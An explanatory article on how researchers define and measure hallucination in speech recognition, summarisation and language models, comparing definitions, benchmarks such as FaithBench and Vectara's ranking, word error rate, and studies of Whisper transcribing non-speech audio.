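# What counts as a hallucination in AI systems, and which erroneous outputs count as harmful

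## How the word hallucination came to cover several kinds of error

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is, loosely, fluent output with no basis in the source material or in fact, such as a sentence in a transcript that nobody spoke, a detail in a summary that is not in the article, or a chatbot's recommendation of a book that does not exist. The word reached the general public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers in several fields had already used it for years, for somewhat different errors, and they have never settled on a common definition. The lack of one matters most for the hallucination rates that developers and academics publish, because a hospital or police force that compares two rates may be comparing counts of different kinds of error.

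Suppose a language model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Sherlock Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) expect researchers to disagree about whether this answer is a hallucination. A researcher who works on summarisation might say it is, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on open-domain question answering, where a model answers from general knowledge, might say it is not, because it is true. They disagree only about whether the answer should match the passage or the world. A developer's claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore has no definite meaning unless readers know which standard the developer used.

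### What there is to check against

Part of the disagreement goes back to the systems themselves, which take in different things and so leave different things to check.

A speech recogniser converts sound to text. Older ones converted audio to speech sounds, then sounds to written characters, then characters to words. Recent ones map audio to words in a single model trained on years' worth of recordings and their transcripts. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* that both kinds combine evidence from the audio about which sounds occurred with what they have learned about which words are likely. A recogniser can therefore output a likely word that nobody said.

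Because a recording is not text, evaluators compare the machine's transcript with a reference transcript made by a human. Making one takes judgement. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting the machine's output one after another, over several rounds, and still found 69 stretches of speech that they judged unintelligible. The recogniser had supplied words for 57 of these. They left all 69 out of their analysis because they had no reliable reading to compare with the machine's.

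A summariser takes in a document and produces a shorter text that should keep the document's main information. A reader can check the summary directly by looking for each of its statements in the document. Comparing a machine's summary with a human's works less well. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used the journalists' introductory sentences to BBC articles as reference summaries, and they note that those sentences often add true information missing from the rest of the article.

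A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training a model first to predict the next word in a large body of text from the Internet, and then to produce answers that human raters prefer. A summary of a document supplied by the user can be checked against that document, but when the user asks who won a prize and supplies no document, the answer can only be checked against the facts, which in practice means somebody's record of them.

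Two terms help distinguish these cases. The source is the document, recording or other input that an output should represent. A claim is a statement in the output that one can check on its own, and one sentence may contain several. Liu and colleagues imagine an article saying that a company reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A summary saying that the company "exceeded" expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion makes a correct claim about the revenue and a wrong one about the expectations.

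An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world, even if no source says so. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this distinction from Maynez and colleagues. They note that some researchers use the source as their standard of fact, which makes the two terms mean the same thing.

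Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy don't always go together, though. One of the survey's examples is a news article which reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, with a summary that gives the year as 2021. That summary is neither faithful nor factual. If the article itself had misprinted the year as 2021, a summary that repeated 2021 would be faithful but false, and a summary that gave 2019 would be true but unfaithful. The answer about Sherlock Holmes is also true but unfaithful.

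### Three errors with one score

Speech researchers have a standard measure of error, and it takes no account of what an error means. The word error rate, or WER, compares the machine's transcript with the reference transcript word by word:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. In Harrington and colleagues' example, a speaker says "I was at home", so N is 4.

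| Machine transcript | Error | WER |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | one substitution | (1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25% |
| I was home | one deletion | (0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25% |
| I was not at home | one insertion | (0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 25% |

The dropped "at" changes nothing a reader would care about. In a police interview, the other two errors could matter a great deal, because "he" makes the alibi someone else's and "not" negates it. Harrington and colleagues warn that errors like these could influence an investigation or later be used as evidence against the speaker.

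Word error rate (WER) can also count one mistake as several. In one recording, the system transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". That conventionally counts as three errors, one substitution and two insertions, although the system misrecognised only one word. The best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, now have a WER of about 4.4%. Those errors could be almost all dropped "at"s, or they could include a few added "not"s, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. WER also doesn't distinguish words the system misrecognised from words it made up, so speech researchers who wanted to discuss made-up words needed another term.

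### From a compliment to a complaint

The term was first used approvingly. In computer vision, Ji and colleagues recall, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used "hallucination" for the useful invention of detail, as when a program makes a sharp picture out of a coarse one. An early use of the word for language was similarly good-humoured. In a blog post of May 2015, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described training a small model on the raw text of Wikipedia and letting it write pages of its own. One page contained a web address that did not exist, and he explained that "the model just hallucinated it". The made-up address was hardly a fault, since he had asked for an imitation of Wikipedia. As late as 2020, Maynez and colleagues wrote that open-ended generation, in which a model continues a text, "requires the model to hallucinate text".

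"Hallucination" became a term of criticism in machine translation, where the output should follow a source text. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) found that they could make translation systems produce output "completely untethered from the source material", which they called hallucinations. They considered these outputs serious because they disturb users' trust and can be found with a simple search. Under this narrow definition, a system that translates "Thursday" as "Tuesday" has made a mistake but has not hallucinated, because its sentence is still tied to the original.

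Summarisation researchers applied the word to smaller errors. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support, even a single wrong first name. They exempt paraphrases and anything that a reader could infer from the document. Correct information that the document lacks still counts, and they call it a "factual hallucination". They also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what the source says, from extrinsic ones, which add something that it neither states nor implies.

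Two years later, Ji and colleagues reviewed work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks, and defined hallucination across all of them as text that is "nonsensical, or unfaithful to the provided source input" ("source content" in their section on definitions). They call this the most inclusive and standard definition. One of their examples is a Chinese sentence meaning "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". They count both "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" as hallucinated translations of it. Neither is untethered from the source in the 2018 sense, since both still mention the bookstore. Ji and colleagues report that most work on translation keeps to that narrower sense.

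The meaning of "source" had widened too. In the survey it may be an article, a table of basketball scores or the earlier turns of a conversation, and for question answering it may be world knowledge in general. When the source is world knowledge, any factual error counts as a hallucination. But the survey also keeps the older sense. It counts a language model as hallucinating when it reproduces somebody's real email address or telephone number from its training data, because the information, though correct, does not appear in the input.

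By March 2023, the wording of the definition had changed too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes hallucinated content as "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", with "untruthful" in place of "unfaithful" and "certain sources" in place of "the provided source". A footnote distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the closed-domain kind, the user has told the model to use only the information in a given text and the model adds something else. In the open-domain kind, the model "confidently provides false information about the world" without having been given a text. OpenAI checked for closed-domain hallucinations using human raters and GPT-4 itself as a classifier, and checked for open-domain ones against a set of real-world outputs that had drawn complaints of inaccuracy. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations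 and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

Popular usage has mostly followed the open-domain sense, in which a hallucination is any falsehood that a chatbot states confidently. Specialists have also extended the word to systems that act as well as write. Liu and colleagues find it applied to actions that do not fit the instructions or the state of the environment. For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for definitions of the term and found no consistent use.

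### Where the definitions part

Definitions of hallucination differ most deeply in what evaluators check an output against. They check a transcript against the recording, a summary against the document, an answer to a general question against facts about the world, and an agent's output against the state of its surroundings. The choice usually makes no difference, since most documents are roughly true. But when the source is fictional, mistaken or out of date, the choice can determine whether an output counts as an error, and a user may well want to know which standard the system follows.

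Researchers also disagree about whether to count additions to the source as errors when they are true. Such additions are errors if the measure is faithfulness to the source, but not if it is factuality. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus among summarisation researchers in 2020, and favoured accepting additions that are true and improve the summary. Ji and colleagues find less tolerance for additions in summarisation than in open-ended dialogue, where a system that never went beyond its source would make the conversation dull.

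Even if hallucination is defined only by truth, a literally accurate statement may still count as one. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a machine-written basketball report which says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would call the statement a hallucination because most readers will wrongly believe that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, even though every number is right.

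The definitions by Maynez and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues do not mention the model's confidence, but OpenAI's footnote on open-domain hallucination does. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose making confidence a requirement. On their view, a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but maybe" is not a hallucination, because it warns the reader, and neither is declining to answer.

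Most published work does not make that distinction. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also asked 24 of the first authors, a small sample. Twenty-three said that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said that they had done so in their own work.

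Nearly all of these definitions leave out harm. Reiter gives the example of a system that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. If the system wrongly writes that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment. The same error about the patient's wife would probably have no consequences. Both sentences are equally unfaithful and false, and a hallucination rate gives them equal weight. Reiter would prefer a system that hallucinated more often if fewer of its hallucinations did harm. To choose on that basis, somebody has to grade the harm and decide whether to grade it from the words alone or from what a doctor, a detective or a patient would do after reading them.

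## Summarisation: text that the source document does not support

In practice, people who check summaries against a source document have to interpret, and they have the most trouble agreeing about statements that are true or plausible but that the document never makes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), however, gives as a reason for studying hallucination in summaries that a checker can take the information straight from the document "without requiring interpretation".

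### One article about the London mayoral election

Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if it contains even one span that the source document does not support. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but does not say that he had held it. This is an intrinsic hallucination, because the system combined material from the document into a claim that the document does not make. Another system's summary referred to "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel does not appear in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination.

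The article also never gives the year of the election, "2016", which appears in one system's summary and in the sentence that the BBC's journalist wrote to introduce the story. The year is correct, but the same system named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist, and described him as running for Labour.

Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist summarising it might well write "President Obama". The phrase combines two things the article mentions into a claim the article does not make, but no reader would object to it.

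### Four systems and the BBC's journalists

To find out how common these errors were, Maynez and colleagues picked 500 BBC articles at random. For each article they collected five single-sentence summaries, one from each of four systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked any words the article did not support, and labelled those words intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word of it.

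| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not assessed |

Every system hallucinated in more than 70% of its summaries, and so did the journalists. The journalists added outside information more often than any of the systems, but they seldom misrepresented the article.

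Training partly explains how often the systems produced unsupported text. They had learned to summarise from about 204,000 of the journalists' introductory sentences, some of which contained information that was not in the article, and they also added information of their own. PtGen, which can copy words directly from the article, added the least but misrepresented the article the most.

The journalists, however, knew what they were adding, and Maynez and colleagues presumed their sentences to be true and left them out of the second round of annotation. In that round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but the annotators judged each summary as a whole. A summary passed only if they found support for everything in it, so one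 with the right year and the wrong surname would fail.

### Rates for newer models

Those systems are long obsolete. For more recent models, the most widely used figures come from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations and ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising. In late 2025 it moved the ranking to a new set of more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

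The rates of over 70% and, five years later, around 10% come from different tasks, so they do not show a fall of that size. The older systems were imitating BBC introductions, whereas Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." That is stricter than the 2020 definition, which allows a summary to state whatever follows from the document. A model that readily draws inferences could do badly even if its inferences were sound. This may be why some models known for their reasoning rank low, but Vectara offers no explanation. It leaves out any article that a model declines to summarise, and reports separately how often each model answers.

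The other difference is that a detection program, not a human, judges the summaries in Vectara's ranking. It gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of them at Vectara, tested an open version of this program on four collections of human-labelled summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has supplied.) When it judged whole summaries, the program's balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, where guessing scores 50%. The best general-purpose language model they tested without labelled examples averaged 77.4%. Vectara's ranking is decent evidence that the models of late 2025 still put unsupported material into summaries, but with detectors this weak, it is rather poor evidence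 of how often they do.

### The case for keeping to the document

Suppose a solicitor reads in a summary of a letter that the sender mentioned the 1 March deadline. The deadline was real, but the letter does not mention it, and the case depends on whether the sender knew about it. For this reader, a true addition is at least as bad as a false one, and it may be worse because if she looks up the date, she will find that it is right.

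The best argument for requiring the source to support every statement in a summary is that even a true addition can give the reader a false belief about the document's contents. People usually ask for a summary because they want to know what a particular document says. An ordinary summary doesn't show which statements come from the document and which come from the model's general knowledge, so the reader will attribute all of them to the document.

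Strictness also makes checking easier, because an annotator needs only the document to check for support. Checking for truth requires outside sources, which sometimes don't settle the matter.

A well-known weakness of the rule is that a program can satisfy it by copying. Maynez and colleagues note that the first sentence of any article will always pass a test of whether the article supports it. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model which repeated the entire article would technically avoid hallucination. Evaluators who require strict support therefore also need some measure of the summary's quality.

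The rule also doesn't suit every task. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven kinds of hallucination, including "baseless information", which it counts only where the task demands strict adherence to the source, because some tasks ask the model for new information. It also counts omissions where the task calls for a complete account of the source. The 2020 definition doesn't cover omissions, so a summary can be faithful under it even if it leaves out the one fact the reader needed.

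### The case for Mr Juncker's first name

Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that are true. They give the example of a sports report, which is more engaging when the writer knows the game and can add some context.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) go further in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, arguing that some additions help the reader understand the summary. In their example, a news article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", while the machine's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct but do not appear in the article. They help a reader who has never heard of Juncker understand why his proposals matter.

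To allow such additions while catching false ones, a developer needs some way to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues propose one for what they call entities, which include people, places, dates and numbers. They blank out the entity in the summary and calculate two probabilities:

prior = P(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(entity | rest of the summary, source document)

A language model computes the prior from only the summary with the gap in it. A second model, trained to fill such gaps in human-written summaries, computes the posterior from both the summary and the source. If an entity is several tokens long, each model multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens.

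The idea is that a source should make a correct entity more likely, even when the source does not contain it. An article about the European Parliament, a migration crisis and a Mr Juncker should make "Jean-Claude" a much better guess than it would be without the article. The researchers assume that the source will provide little extra evidence for a wrong entity, so its probabilities with and without the source will be close. A simple classifier then compares each new entity with the 20 most similar ones that humans have already labelled. It measures similarity by the two probabilities and by whether the entity appears in the source.

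For those labels, two of the researchers and three graduate students went through 800 summaries from BART, a more recent summarisation model than the four in the 2020 study. They found 2,838 entities, of which the source supported 1,921. Of the rest, 441 were true additions, 421 were false additions, and 55 were intrinsic hallucinations, which the researchers set aside. If a search neither confirmed nor contradicted an entity, the annotators labelled it as false.

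The classifier judged whether an entity was factual with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a crude rule that only checks whether the entity appears in the source. The probabilities are useful for telling true additions from false ones, but they made almost no difference to the simpler task of spotting unsupported entities (93.1% against 92.9%).

So about half of the added entities were true, while Maynez and colleagues had found over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations to be erroneous. The results differ partly because the first concerns single names, dates and numbers, while the second concerns whole sentences, which a single false detail makes erroneous. Maynez and colleagues also tested weaker systems and accepted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed. Cao and colleagues cite the 2020 study as finding hallucinations in 64.1% of the summaries from a BERT-based system, but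 that is BertS2S's rate for extrinsic hallucinations alone. Its rate for both kinds together was 73.1%.

The sorting method is 91% accurate, so it misclassifies roughly one entity in eleven. It also does not check entities against an outside source, so it could accept a wrong name to which both models assign a high probability. Whether an addition is true can also depend on the source's date. Juncker was President of the Commission from 2014 to 2019, so that title would be wrong in a summary of an article from 2013.

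### What doctors add

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that hospital doctors, like journalists, write summaries that go beyond the source document. They studied 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. Two medical students in their final stages of training compared each summary with the section of the patient's notes that describes the hospital stay, and marked everything that this section did not support. They found 286 hallucinations, or nearly three per summary. Only 15 of these contradicted the notes, and the others added details that the notes did not mention, such as a condition or a time.

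Hegselmann and colleagues put "hallucinations" in inverted commas here and say that such additions usually should not count as errors. The doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, the information may be in a part of the record that the annotators did not see, or the plan may have changed just before the patient left. The researchers used the single section to keep the labelling manageable, and acknowledge that this probably inflated the count. They also allowed some unsupported text, namely general advice such as telling patients to take their medicines as prescribed.

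A count of unsupported statements thus depends on how much of the source the annotators can see. It is also a poor guide to whether the writer had good grounds for those statements, because the doctor's grounds were often outside the text.

A language model does not have those grounds, but it can learn to add unsupported statements from the summaries it is trained on. When the researchers trained the model Llama 2 on the 100 original summaries, it produced an average of 2.60 hallucinations per summary. When they removed or replaced the unsupported statements in the training summaries and trained it again, the average fell to 1.55. The model's new summaries left out no more key facts than its earlier ones.

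In one case, the notes said only that a patient was taking metformin, a diabetes drug. The model trained on the original summaries told her to increase her dose to 1,000 mg twice a day. Hegselmann and colleagues describe nearly all the additions in this example, including the dose, as reasonable advice common in patient summaries. That seems generous, because the instruction would be legitimate and important if a doctor had just changed the prescription, but nobody had ordered this change. The instruction counts as one hallucination in the annotation, the same as the unsupported adjective "mild" in the same summary, because the annotation does not grade additions by the clinical damage they could do.

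### Labels for the grey area

If some additions are welcome and others are not, annotators could be given more than two labels. FaithBench, a benchmark that Forrest Bao and colleagues released in 2024, does this. It contains summaries of news and reference articles by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and human annotators sorted them with four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
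|---|---|
| Consistent | No hallucination |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it |
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination; the answer may depend on whom one asks |
| Unwanted | Clearly a hallucination, and not benign |

These labels do not match the older definitions. Maynez and colleagues do not count a valid inference from the document as a hallucination, whereas FaithBench can count a logically supported statement as a benign hallucination. FaithBench divides unwanted hallucinations into intrinsic, where the passage contradicts the statement, and extrinsic, a category that excludes true statements. The "2016" in the London summary is a standard extrinsic hallucination under the 2020 definition but would be benign in FaithBench. Two papers could therefore both report a rate of extrinsic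 hallucination, and cite the same earlier work for the term, but classify every true addition differently.

The annotators agreed fairly well about the clear cases. Their agreement was 0.748 without the grey labels, where 1 is perfect agreement, and fell to 0.679 and then 0.58 as the grey labels were included. People can mostly tell a bad summary from a clean one, but they are much less sure which additions a reader would welcome. Since "benign" is defined by what a reader would accept, annotators who apply it have to guess how someone else would react.

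The choice of labels also changes how the models rank. If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49.18% of its summaries and ranked fourth of the ten models. If benign and questionable ones count as well, its rate was 83.61% and it ranked joint seventh. About a third of its summaries therefore contained benign or questionable hallucinations but no unwanted ones. A solicitor and a newspaper reader could sensibly choose different models based on the same annotations.

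These rates are far higher than readers should expect in ordinary use, because FaithBench uses articles chosen because their summaries had caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors. This makes it useful for studying hard cases but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

Later work by Tamber and colleagues shows how much the hallucination rate depends on which labels count. They gave each of FaithBench's 750 summaries the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, which made 396 summaries unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent. The hallucination rate is 53% if only unwanted summaries count, 62% if questionable ones count too, and 73% if benign ones also count. The original FaithBench evaluation used the worst label that any annotator had given, and it grouped questionable summaries with unwanted ones and benign summaries with consistent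 ones. Tamber and colleagues excluded questionable and benign summaries from their main test. The two papers used different rules even though several people worked on both.

Automatic judges also have trouble with benign additions. Tamber and colleagues built a system called FaithJudge, which shows a language model several human-labelled summaries of an article and then asks it to judge a new summary of the same article. On the clear cases its balanced accuracy reached 84%, well above that of detectors given no examples. Of the 84 benign summaries, it classified 50 as consistent and 34 as hallucinated. When the researchers added "benign" as a third option, it applied that label to only 10 of them. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, a few of which Tamber and colleagues believe are wrong.

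Other benchmarks obscure borderline cases by converting graded judgements into yes-or-no labels. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes how one of them, DiverSumm, does this for its different collections. In two collections, annotators had scored each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and DiverSumm labels a summary faithful only if it scored 5, so a 4 gets the same label as a 1. In a collection of scientific abstracts, a majority of annotators must have given the top score for a summary to count as faithful.

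Annotators can agree on these errors. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, reports agreement between its two annotators of 0.82 for errors about time and 1.00 for errors about numbers, relationships, causes and invented events. Its categories are more concrete than "benign", which must help. The fictional source may also help. Nobody can defend an event that a summary adds to a novel by saying it really happened, so the hardest of FaithBench's questions rarely comes up.

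### What readers would have to show

The dispute over true additions is partly about what a summary is for, which no experiment can settle. But both sides also make assumptions about readers. Those who want strict support assume that readers will think an addition came from the document, while those who would allow true additions assume that the additions help people understand. In all the studies above, annotators judged summaries with the source at hand, but ordinary readers of a summary do not have it.

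A suitable experiment would give people different summaries of the same article. One version would keep strictly to the source, another would include true additions, and a third would include false additions of the same kind. Readers would then answer questions about the subject and, separately, about what the article said. If the true additions improved answers about the subject without making answers about the article worse, Cao and colleagues would have a strong case. If readers confidently credited the article with things it never said, and accepted the false additions as readily as the true ones, unmarked additions would be hard to defend wherever readers need to know what the document says. A fourth version could mark the additions, for instance with brackets, to test whether this keeps the benefit and removes the confusion.

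The experiment would also have to record what readers already knew, because that can affect how well a summary works for them. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments, with 199, 191 and 203 participants. Each person read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. The simplest summaries generally worked best for people who knew little about the topic. People who knew more gained nothing from the simplification and were more likely to skip parts of the simplest versions, most often the part about the study's limitations. The experiments did not test unsupported additions.

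Something similar is probably true of additions. A reader who has never heard of Juncker benefits most from being told his title and is also the least likely to notice if it is wrong.

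## Speech recognition: fluent text that was never spoken

Unlike a summary, a transcript should repeat its source word for word, so every wrong word is unfaithful to the recording. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that recognises "the sky" as "this guy" (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). Ji and colleagues' definition of hallucination covers any text that is unfaithful to its source, so it would include this error as well as a whole invented sentence. A hallucination rate based on that definition would measure much the same thing as word error rate (WER), so speech researchers use narrower definitions.

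### Mishearing, inventing and looping

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define a hallucination as a transcript that is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. They consider the fluency dangerous because people reading a transcript, such as one of a lecture, may not be listening to the speaker. They distinguish hallucinations from phonetic errors, where the system writes words that sound like the right ones, and from oscillations, where it repeats the same few words in a loop. The table gives their example of each, with the word error rate (WER) calculated by the usual formula.

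| Error | Speaker's words | Machine transcript | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic error | millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch | miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch | 50% |
| Hallucination | captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now | "will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is", then 22 more words | 283% |
| Oscillation | indeed ah | "a ay indeed", then "ay" nine times | 550% |

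WER can exceed 100% because it is the number of errors, including inserted words, divided by the number of words spoken. In these examples, the loop has the highest WER, even though it contains one of the speaker's two words and the hallucination contains none of the speaker's twelve.

To tell these errors apart automatically, Frieske and Shi compare the machine's transcript with the reference transcript in three steps:

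1. They calculate the WER. If it is below 30%, the transcript is too close to the speech to count as a hallucination.
2. They calculate the cosine similarity between the two texts, after turning each into a vector (a list of numbers). If o is the vector for the output and r the vector for the reference, cos(o, r) = (o · r) / (‖o‖ ‖r‖). A value near 1 means that the texts are closely related, and a value near 0 means that they are not. A hallucination must score below 0.2.
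3. They calculate the output's perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text. For a text W of n words with probability P(W), perplexity is (1 / P(W))^(1/n). Fluent text has low perplexity, and a jumble of words has high perplexity. A hallucination must score below 200.

A phonetic error can have a high WER, but it usually keeps enough of the sentence to score well on similarity, as does a loop that includes the speaker's words. Frieske and Shi found similarity much more useful than perplexity, which they used only to exclude nonsense. They set the thresholds from the distribution of errors in their own data, and acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb.

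### Provoking hallucinations with noise

Hallucinations are rare in clear recordings, so Frieske and Shi tried to provoke them. They trained five versions of the same recogniser on about 360 hours of audiobooks. Four versions also received 10,000 recordings paired with the wrong text, equal to roughly 8% of the original data. To test each version, they took the recordings it had transcribed with a WER below 30%, added random noise at the beginning, and had it transcribe them again. If the new transcript met all three conditions, they counted it as a hallucination caused by the noise.

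The method extends one from *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Firat, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018), which found that translation systems hallucinated most when a word was added at the start of a sentence. In speech recognition, one second of fairly loud noise at the start of the recording was most effective at causing hallucinations. Noise throughout the recording mostly produced more phonetic errors.

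| Mismatched training data | Average WER | Effect of noise at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | Errors much as before |
| Repeated recordings, each time with a different wrong text | 12.2% | Phonetic errors much as before |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong text | 13.9% | More hallucinations |
| Ten wrong pairs, repeated many times | 15.4% | More loops |
| Different recordings with the same few wrong texts | 27.4% | Mostly copies of those texts, with or without noise |

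A developer who saw only the WERs could not tell which of these systems invented text. The version most susceptible to hallucination has a WER between those of a version with no marked tendency and one that loops. Frieske and Shi describe its WER as similar to that of the normally trained version, which is a little generous because it is about a fifth higher, but ordinary mishearings could just as well have caused the increase. Their evidence is also weaker because these WERs belong to the versions with 8% mismatched data, while the error patterns became clear only when they doubled the share to 16%.

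The method also needs adjusting for each set of recordings. The same noise was too weak to cause hallucinations with Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, which are often already noisy.

The thresholds also performed badly when Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, applied them to transcripts from other recognisers and compared the results with human judgements. Two human annotators had an agreement score of 0.71, but the thresholds scored 0.00 against a human. When a recogniser turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", the human labelled it a hallucination, but the thresholds did not classify it as one. Atwany and colleagues describe these as raw agreement scores, but a raw score of zero would mean that the thresholds and the human almost never gave the same label, which seems unlikely. A score corrected for chance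 would make more sense. Either way, thresholds that Frieske and Shi tuned on audiobooks and deliberately mistrained systems evidently do not transfer well.

### Recordings with no speech in them

Barański and colleagues agreed with Frieske and Shi that a hallucination has no connection to the speech in sound or meaning, but they thought such a connection was hard to measure. They avoided the problem by using recordings in which nobody speaks. The correct transcript of these recordings is empty, so any words in the system's output must be invented.

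Researchers tested the large-v3 version of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI first released in 2022. They took four public sound collections, removed all music and any file whose label suggested human voices, and added files of silence and artificial noise. Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the 301,317 files, or 40.3%. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Both phrases probably come from the video subtitles in Whisper's training data.

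In June 2026, Aparin, Popov and colleagues reported a rate more than twice as high for the same model. Their paper, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, gives a baseline of 86.88%, before any attempt to reduce it.

The two groups used different recordings. Barański and colleagues took 84% of their files from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips. Aparin and colleagues' later test used no AudioSet clips and drew roughly equally on UrbanSound8K (street sounds), WHAM! and FSD50K (a broad mixture of sounds). UrbanSound8K clips last at most four seconds, and clip length affects how often Whisper produces text. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty.

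Aparin and colleagues also left clips containing speech and music in their main FSD50K set, but removing those clips lowered the rate for that set only from 75.0% to 73.6%.

The studies differ more in how they score the output. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech and calculates a confidence score for the words it produces. By default, it discards the text only if the no-speech probability is high and the confidence score is low. Aparin and colleagues count every clip that gets past this filter as a hallucination, without looking at the text. Barański and colleagues count a clip only if its text contains letters or numbers, so a lone full stop does not count.

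A rough calculation suggests that the scoring explains most of the gap. In a separate test of 8,272 AudioSet clips, Barański and colleagues' rates for different types of sound average about 41%. If the rest of AudioSet is similar, the other 48,000 files in their main test must have averaged about 35%. Most of those files came from FSD50K and UrbanSound8K. Aparin and colleagues report 74% for FSD50K (without speech and music) and 96% for UrbanSound8K.

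Other groups have tested the same model on these collections, and their results also vary with the scoring. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counts any non-empty output as a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) first discards the text whenever Whisper's no-speech probability exceeds 0.6, regardless of the model's confidence in the words, and counts whatever remains.

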